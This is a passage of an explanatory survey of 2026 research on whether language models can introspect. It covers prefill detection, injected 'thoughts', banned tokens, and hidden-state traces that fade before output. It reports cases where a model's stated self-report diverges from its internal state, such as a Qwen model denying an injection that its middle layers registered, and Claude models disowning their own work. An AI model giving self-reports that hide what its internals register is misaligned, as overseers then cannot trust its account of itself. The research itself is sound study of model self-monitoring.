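In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, but forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether that opening had been prefilled. On five topics where detection was reliable, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the keys and values stored for the request with those from "Describe haggis", the probability fell below 0.01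 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, even though the text had not changed.

The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had generated itself. This worked on all eight topics, but only when the researchers could choose the best moment for the swap. They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the swap also replaces the request, and "Haggis is" is an obvious way to begin a description of haggis, so the model may have compared its answer only with the question.

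### Traces of forced text in the probabilities

Text forced into a model's output can also change the token probabilities without any report from the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured the entropy (spread) of each model's next-token distribution as it read all five models' answers. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

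They trace part of this effect to surprise, the negative logarithm of a token's probability just before it appeared. In the toy model, "time" has a surprise of 0.41 and "hill" has a surprise of 2.41. The entropy is the probability-weighted average surprise of all three tokens, which is 0.83. In Llama, tokens with more surprise than this average tended to raise the entropy at the next step, and tokens with less tended to lower it. Steering hidden states along directions that represent surprise changed the entropy in the same way.

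The model's explicit verdict did not depend on those directions. When the researchers kept only the part of the haggis swap that lay along them, the verdict stayed the same. The remaining part changed it as much as the full swap did. Forced text affects both the output probabilities and the model's report, but the two seem to depend on different internal information.

A model can correctly report whether it wrote a piece of text without consulting a stored intention. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted models' usual preferences, such as liking independent games more than blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But much of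 the evidence for recognising insertions came from writing style, and in one set of transcripts Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

### Whether a model can notice a ban

A banned token is harder for a model to detect than an unlikely word such as "bread", because the model's next most likely token replaces the banned one. If a ban on "time" makes the toy model write "midnight", nothing looks wrong, since "midnight" had about a one-in-four chance of being sampled without the ban. If the same model happened to write the same text without a ban, its hidden states would be identical, so it would be just as likely to report a ban.

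The model's only evidence that a word was banned is therefore indirect and comes from the text already written. A common word may be missing throughout, or the model may have written "midnight" where its stored state strongly favoured "time". The second clue resembles the one in Lindsey's experiment, but it is weak unless the banned word was nearly certain to come next.

One anecdote illustrates the problem. A user set a logit bias against "I", "I'm" and "I'll" in GPT-4o, told the model that one pronoun was blocked, and asked it to find out which by writing and looking for gaps. GPT-4o proposed several test sentences, including "___ am here to help", and then suggested that the missing word could be "you" or "they". The user suspected that the model had been about to write "I" and that the bias had forced it to choose another word.

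If so, the ban also stopped the model from giving the correct answer, which was the banned word itself. The user had asked for a synonym to get around this, but "I" has almost no synonyms. A numbered list of pronouns would let the model answer with a digit, so the test could distinguish failing to notice the ban from being unable to name the word. A fair test would also need many trials, including some without a ban.

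### Reports of planted concepts

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought", added a concept vector to their hidden states, and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain its success.

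Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise report that models detect injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly but could not reliably identify the concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

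*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether Lindsey's trials show even that models can detect changes to their activations. Every altered state in those trials was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would give the same answers. The researchers added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models.

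Researchers re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the models or better, so the models could have inferred the labels from the text. The essay *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether injections also make open models say "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that the models' reports do not meet the conditions for introspection.

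A model's denial is not conclusive either. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its sampled text that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. The logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, but these signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

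### Thinking of one word while writing another

In a last experiment, Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He measured how closely the hidden states at the sentence's words aligned with the vector for "aquariums". The alignment was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", but in both cases it was higher than for other unrelated words. As in the white bear study, mentioning the word may be enough to raise the alignment. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

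A 2026 replication found the same difference in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The difference did not clearly grow or shrink with model size, which makes sophisticated self-monitoring an unlikely explanation. The replication favours a simpler mechanism that Lindsey had already suggested, in which the instruction marks the word as worth attending to and attention then copies more information about it to later positions. Neither study traced the attention heads that would do this.

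In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and the largest Qwen3 models, the trace of aquariums faded to the level of unrelated words by the last layer. Other models kept some of it. But in the open models where the replication measured token probabilities, the words of the required sentence still had a high probability under both instructions. Someone who saw only the most probable tokens would have seen little sign of the aquariums.
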